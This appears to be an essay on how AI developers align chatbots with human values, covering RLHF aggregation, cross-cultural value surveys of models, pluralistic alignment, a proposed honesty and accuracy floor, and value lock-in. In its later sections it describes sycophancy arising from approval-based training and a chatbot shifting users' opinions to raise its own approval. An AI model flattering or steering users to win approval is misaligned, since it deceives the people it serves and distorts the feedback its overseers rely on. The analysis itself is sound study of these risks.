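AI developers start by showing raters a prompt with two possible answers and asking them to choose the better one. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) note in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that the raters have often been crowdworkers, technology workers and university students, who don't represent the world's population. A choice also doesn't show why a rater preferred an answer, how strongly, or whether she was thinking of her own taste or of the public good. OpenAI asked the raters for its InstructGPT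 model to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but it still combined their verdicts into a single score.

The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives every answer a number, R. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

Freedman explains in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) that researchers use a probability here because people make mistakes, especially when two answers are close in quality. But the formula doesn't distinguish mistakes from disagreement. If 70 of 100 raters choose the answer that advises the father against smacking, the reward model learns to score it about 0.85 (ln(0.7/0.3)) higher than the other answer. It would learn the same difference if all 100 raters held the same opinion and each picked that answer 70 percent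 of the time.

Finally, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because training aims for high scores rather than for answers that match the range of raters' views, an answer preferred by 70 percent of raters can become the one the chatbot gives nearly every time.

When there are more than two possible answers, the result also depends on which ones the raters see. Suppose 100 raters rank three replies to the father.

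| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Smack him | Take away a toy | Only talk to him |
| 40 | Take away a toy | Only talk to him | Smack him |

If every pair comes up equally often, "take away a toy" wins 70 percent of its comparisons, "smack him" 60 percent and "only talk to him" 20 percent. The reward model scores taking away a toy highest, although 60 of the 100 raters would rather smack than take away a toy. If nobody had included the reply about talking, smacking would have won by 60 to 40. Freedman reports a proof that standard RLHF in effect uses the Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another. Most raters presumably don't know that their ratings count as votes, let alone under which rule.

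Developers can also write principles down. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles, and a model also provides feedback that people would otherwise give. People can inspect this list, which they cannot do with thousands of separate ratings. But somebody has to write it, and the model that applies it learned to interpret words like "harmful" from human texts and earlier training. Neuman (2026) argues in *Justice After Identity* that a system that maximises its raters' approval is aligned with that procedure and not necessarily with justice, a point that applies to both methods.

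### What researchers mean by human values

For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 about aligning AI with human values. They found that 79 percent neither defined nor described values, and 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for them. In 91 percent, the researchers didn't refer to any specific group of people whose values the AI should follow. Only 29 papers gave the number of raters, which was usually under 100.

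These percentages are approximate, because pairs of annotators agreed only about 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defined values. The sample also leans towards preferences by design, because Smart and colleagues began with four influential papers on training AI with human feedback and then looked for work that cited them. Starting with moral philosophy would have produced a different sample, but one further from the methods that companies use.

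Preferentism, the view that an AI system should be aligned with the preferences of one or more humans, is easier to defend than this silence about values suggests. Developers don't need a theory of the good to build software that does what people ask. One group of researchers in the sample says it doesn't expect to have to solve the philosophy of human values before it can prevent catastrophes. The InstructGPT team acknowledged that it had aligned its model with the stated preferences of its own raters and researchers, not with human values in general. Preferences are also easy to collect, and relying on them gives ordinary people some power to counter the company's own opinions. For a recipe or a summary, raters' choices are decent evidence of quality.

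The father's question is harder because the person he might hit is neither the user nor a rater. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that nobody can judge whether a system is aligned without specifying for whom, how closely and with what sacrifices. A chatbot could suit its developer and users perfectly and still work against the people their decisions affect.

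Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who named preferentism, object to three of its assumptions: that preferences represent people's values adequately, that being rational means maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that matching AI to preference data is a good way to make AI safe. The first assumption fails for the father if he values his son's wellbeing and prefers smacking only because he believes it works.

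### Whose opinions the models resemble

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5's answers to World Values Survey questions with those of people in 65 countries. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and generally closer to those of rich Western populations than to others. Later results are less consistent. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison with 20 countries, in which ten models mostly took a moderate position between the countries and matched the United States best. Yet in another study, cited in *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), GPT-4 matched Chinese values better than American ones.

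Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They measured the distance between each model's answers and those of people in a particular country on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking in the local language hardly helped, and for three of the models it made the match slightly worse. Telling GPT-5.4 that the user came from the country reduced the distance only from 0.343 to 0.336, while asking it to predict how someone from that country would answer reduced it to 0.270. The matches improved most on religion, gender roles and work, but answers about trust in institutions and views of democracy remained hard to match.

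The distances look large partly because a single answer can't match a population whose members disagree. If people are spread evenly over four ordered options, even a middle option is 0.33 away from them on this measure. The figures are therefore more useful for showing what changes a model's answer than which country it resembles.

A model can also predict opinions without sharing them. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of about 79 to 83 percent of the differences between social groups in European opinion surveys. Such a model could probably tell the father what most parents like him think about smacking, but that doesn't settle whether it should recommend the same thing.

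Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that such surveys of models are unstable. They gave 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed only the presentation. The options ran either from most to least important or the reverse, and the model had to reply with either a number or the full wording. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were also unstable when they chose between job applicants' cover letters written in culturally different tones.

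An earlier study by other researchers made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. Its main findings didn't hold up when Khan and colleagues let a model say it was indifferent. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but the results of Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that wording still matters a great deal. A chatbot's apparently American values may therefore be partly a product of the questionnaire, and a developer can't confirm that training has instilled a particular community's values just by surveying the model.

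### Preferences that change and words that hide disagreement

The human judgments in the comparison also change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each person completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons over a period of up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison between 6 and 20 percent of the time, and they were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other.

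Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, taking fewer facts about the patients into account. Others varied without any clear pattern. A developer would want to follow a change that came from reflection and ignore one that came from tiredness, but can't tell from the choices which it was. Someone who stops considering a patient's past crimes may have decided the crimes are irrelevant, or may just want to finish the survey. AI models were also less accurate at predicting the choices of the less consistent participants.

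Asking people to explain what they want produces richer answers but not much more agreement. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed statements by 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness, at 49 percent, was the only value that more than a quarter of them asked for, and they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted views that most people reject. Participants were openly divided over safety restrictions. However, they were English-speaking crowdworkers who wrote about 40 words each, so someone who didn't mention truthfulness wasn't necessarily against it.

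### Fair principles, social roles and public input

If preferences conflict, waver and leave out the child, a developer might look for principles that people with different values could all accept. The philosopher Iason Gabriel has defended this idea, and with Geoff Keeling he proposes aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) finds this more plausible than assuming that one set of values is correct, but objects that the problem then becomes how to define a fair process.

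The objection has some force, because two processes that both look fair can lead to different principles. Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, race, talents or religion. Suppose they must choose between two designs for an AI tutor. The first raises the test scores of 90% of students by ten points and does nothing for the rest, while the second raises everyone's by seven. Harsanyi, who used a similar device, thought people would maximise their expected benefit, so they would choose the first design, with its expected gain of nine points. Rawls thought they would protect whoever came off worst, which favours the second.

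Moving the problem can still be progress, because either version of the veil of ignorance would require the father to consider that he might turn out to be the child.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an AI with the standards of the social role it fills, such as tutor or medical assistant, provided that everyone with a stake in the role could agree on them. Such standards explain much that preferences don't, such as why a doctor who gives a patient unwelcome news is doing the job properly. But people also learn from their culture what a good tutor does. Parents whose schools taught deference may want a tutor that discourages argument, while parents whose schools taught the opposite may want one that encourages it. Kazeev and Phan add that people with bad values may negotiate standards that endorse those values. Small children have a large stake in the standards for parenting advice but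 can't take part in the negotiation.

Anthropic's published list of principles for Constitutional AI drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on principles from AI research laboratories. To allow for cultural differences, the list included an instruction to prefer the answer least likely to seem harmful or offensive to a non-Western audience. This treats most of humanity as one audience and relies on a model to predict its reactions. Public consultation could give more people a part in writing an AI's principles, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one attempt to let the public help write such a list, and it included only Americans.

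Consulting more countries would be fairer to the people who were left out. But if most adults in a country favour smacking children, a consultation that faithfully reflected their views would probably recommend it, so the organisers would have to decide beforehand whether some answers were unacceptable.

### Serving many values at once

Researchers on pluralistic alignment try to preserve disagreement instead of averaging it away. They distinguish three approaches, which would give the father different replies. A chatbot with Overton pluralism would lay out the range of reasonable views on smacking. With distributional pluralism, it would give each view in proportion to how many people hold it, so about 30 in 100 fathers might hear that smacking is necessary. With steerable pluralism, it would adopt the outlook that the user or operator selected.

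The distributional version works for simulating a survey but is an odd way to give advice, because what happens to a child would then depend on chance. The steerable version gives the father whatever answer he wants. Overton pluralism is the most sensible of the three here, although somebody has to decide which views are reasonable.

Freedman proposes a way to make the aggregation explicit. The developer first finds a few scales that capture most of the variation in raters' preferences, then builds a personal reward model for each rater from the weight she gives each scale. Suppose an answer scores 3 on one scale and −1 on another. A rater with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives it 2.1 − 0.3 = 1.8, while a rater with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 gives it 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The chatbot then drafts several answers, a jury of these models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses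 instant-runoff voting because chatbots tend to write several nearly identical answers, which don't split the vote under this rule.

An outsider could inspect the jury and the voting rule, which is an advantage over ordinary RLHF. But Freedman's tests with simulated raters show that the jury's make-up and the voting rule can change the outcome substantially, so whoever chooses them has considerable power over the result, as in the vote of the three school governors.

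### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan think that pluralism goes wrong when it covers everything people value. They would give every AI a floor that no group's preferences could lower, with four parts:

- **Competence.** The system should solve the user's actual problem. Developers should test its advice by results, such as whether a patient recovers, and not by whether the user liked it.
- **Factual accuracy.** It should get facts right. Researchers can check this with forecasting scores and by seeing, for example, whether events it calls 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time.
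- **Honesty.** It shouldn't win approval by giving answers that its own internal probabilities indicate are false or misleading. One test is whether its stated confidence stays the same when someone rephrases the question.
- **Lawfulness.** It shouldn't help people pay bribes, fabricate evidence or evade legitimate courts. The standard is whether rules apply predictably and equally to everyone, which is different from whether each law is just.

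Competence is the goal, and the other three limit how the system may pursue it. A chatbot may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a satisfied customer. It may not exaggerate a treatment's chances of success, even to help a patient keep taking it. If a law requires it to leave something out, as the European "right to be forgotten" can, it should omit as little as possible and disclose the omission where that is legal. If a law requires it to assert a falsehood, it should decline to discuss the subject, and if the law forbids that too, the developer has to obey or leave the market.

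Above the minimum standard, the system can adapt to local languages, manners and conventions. It can also adapt its advice on questions such as how to weigh individual ambition against family duty, where no external test favours either side.

Kazeev and Phan's best argument is that developers already accept the principle. Raters tend to reward agreement more than correction, so training on their approval produces sycophancy, a habit of telling users what they want to hear. Developers treat this as a defect to remove, even though the raters' preferences helped cause it.

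The rest of Kazeev and Phan's case relies on surveys in which many or most people hold views that an AI faithful to local values would have to repeat. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. Majorities reject homosexuality across much of the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa and parts of Eurasia, in countries that together have well over two billion adults. Kazeev and Phan also mention majority support in several Muslim-majority countries for punishments that include death for leaving the faith, widespread acceptance of wife-beating in some circumstances, and support for caste segregation in India. There are examples from rich countries too, as 68 percent of Europeans agree that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

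Some of these figures show less than they seem to. The Europeans may be describing corruption they resent, as may the roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt who say people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections. The two billion figure also seems to include people in each country who disagree with the majority. Still, the answers about bribery and punishment show that copying local opinion would sometimes mean endorsing serious wrongs.

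It is less clear that the floor rules those wrongs out. Physical punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. Under the floor, a chatbot would have to tell the father truthfully that smacking can harm a child's development and mental health, and if he wants a happy child, competence would count against smacking. But if he says he wants obedience tonight whatever the consequences, none of the four parts clearly forbids helping him. Helping someone find a spouse of the same caste need not involve any falsehood or crime either. Kazeev and Phan say that separate safety limits on lawful but harmful answers would remain in place. The child's protection would then depend on those limits, which need a moral argument that the floor doesn't supply.

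Critics can also object that the floor is itself cultural, a set of Western Enlightenment values passed off as neutral. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of it comes from within some tradition. They reply that each part can be checked against something other than opinion: accuracy against reality, competence against results, honesty against the system's own probabilities, and lawfulness against how predictably rules apply. They also argue that almost any goal requires these qualities, so the floor, unlike coherent extrapolated volition, doesn't depend on working out what an idealised humanity would want.

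The reply is strongest for accuracy. Whether smacking makes children more obedient next year doesn't depend on who is asking. It is weaker for lawfulness, because a government could enforce a ban on marriage between castes with perfect predictability. An external test also can't show how important the quality it measures is. Researchers can measure how candid a chatbot is with dying patients, but whether to put candour above comfort is a value judgement on which cultures differ. Means that help with almost any goal will also help with bad ones. The floor does stop an AI from misleading people about the facts on which their moral views depend, which is a substantial benefit even if it settles few moral questions by itself.

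### Systems that influence their judges

RLHF takes raters' preferences as given, but once a chatbot is widely used, its raters may already have been taking its advice. A school system can teach its students to prefer that system, and a chatbot could have the same effect on its users.

Suppose 60 of 100 regular users approve of a chatbot's parenting advice. The developer could improve the advice until 70 approve, or the chatbot could keep giving the same advice and gradually win over 20 of the other 40, bringing approval to 80. Training that rewarded approval over many months would favour winning users over, although nobody intended it and the children would be no better off. The incentive is much weaker when outside raters compare two answers once and don't use the chatbot again. It grows when a company trains on feedback from the same users for a long time. Even without this incentive,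 each new round of ratings may come from people whom the previous version influenced. Großmann calls this "performative target shift".

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites experiments that show AI can change opinions. People who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy. In another experiment, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4 percent of the time when it had basic facts about the person it was addressing. AI's influence can also be an improvement. Short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. These experiments show that the danger is plausible but not how large it is, because opinions about a policy or a conspiracy are easier to change than values.

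In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude that developers should govern how AI affects people's preferences, since it will affect them anyway. They want the resulting changes to be coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and empowering for the person. This is a better target than approval, but thorough persuasion could make a change coherent and endorsed on reflection, just as thorough conditioning can help a desire to survive Brandt's therapy. Protection against such persuasion has to come mainly from the requirements about evidence and manipulation, which an outsider can check without asking whether the person is satisfied.

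### A frozen snapshot or continual updating

A developer could avoid this feedback by fixing the AI's values once and never consulting its users again, but this risks what researchers call value lock-in. Freedman imagines that the researchers who founded the field of AI at Dartmouth College in 1956 had immediately succeeded in building a system with their own mid-century values. People today would find it repressive, and its constant use might have slowed the changes in opinion since then.

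Tomašev and colleagues model it with three quantities: a person's values, her AI assistant's picture of those values, and the values that best suit current conditions. Suitable values drift at speed v. At each step, experience moves the person a fraction w of the way towards them, while the assistant's influence pulls her a fraction α of the way towards its picture of her. The assistant updates that picture by a fraction λ of the gap between it and her present values. In the long run, she lags behind the suitable values by

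v(α + λ) / (λw).

With the default settings of v = 0.002, w = 0.05 and α = λ = 0.1, the lag is 0.08, compared with 0.04 if the assistant has no influence. If its influence rises to 0.5, the lag grows to 0.24. If its influence stays at 0.1 but it updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 0.048. As the updating rate approaches zero, so that the assistant is effectively a frozen snapshot, the lag grows without limit.

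The person may not notice, because the gap between her and the assistant is only v/λ, or 0.02 under the default settings. The assistant still seems to understand her well, so she keeps using it while both fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and sycophancy makes it harder to escape.

These results favour updating, but the model assumes that people are better off when their values fit their surroundings. In Germany in the 1930s, an assistant that held people to their earlier values would have lowered their score in the model but might have protected them from antisemitic teaching. Tomašev and colleagues say they aren't making ethical claims and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity.

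Freedman's method for updating with little new data has the same limitation. The developer keeps the original scales and asks new people a few of the old questions to find their weights. As few as ten comparisons may be enough. In Freedman's demonstration, three quarters of the simulated 16th-century raters are traditionalists who count equality as bad, while most of the 21st-century raters value it highly. The method would work equally well if the centuries were reversed, because it tracks changes in opinion in either direction. It may also miss a new moral concern that none of the original scales captured.

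A developer could combine the two by regularly updating manners and contested trade-offs while keeping a floor that doesn't change merely because more people dislike it. Kazeev and Phan would publish each version of the floor with its reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it, so that a good argument could change it.

For everything above the floor, it matters why opinion has changed. Suppose support for smacking in a country falls from 60 to 40 percent. If the fall followed new studies of how smacked children fare, and people who never use the chatbot changed their minds too, the developer would have a good reason to update. If only regular users had changed their minds, the developer should suspect the chatbot's own influence. Comparing regular users with non-users over time would help distinguish these cases, much as Cantoni and colleagues compared Chinese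 provinces with and without the new textbooks. This would work only while enough people still formed their views without the chatbot.
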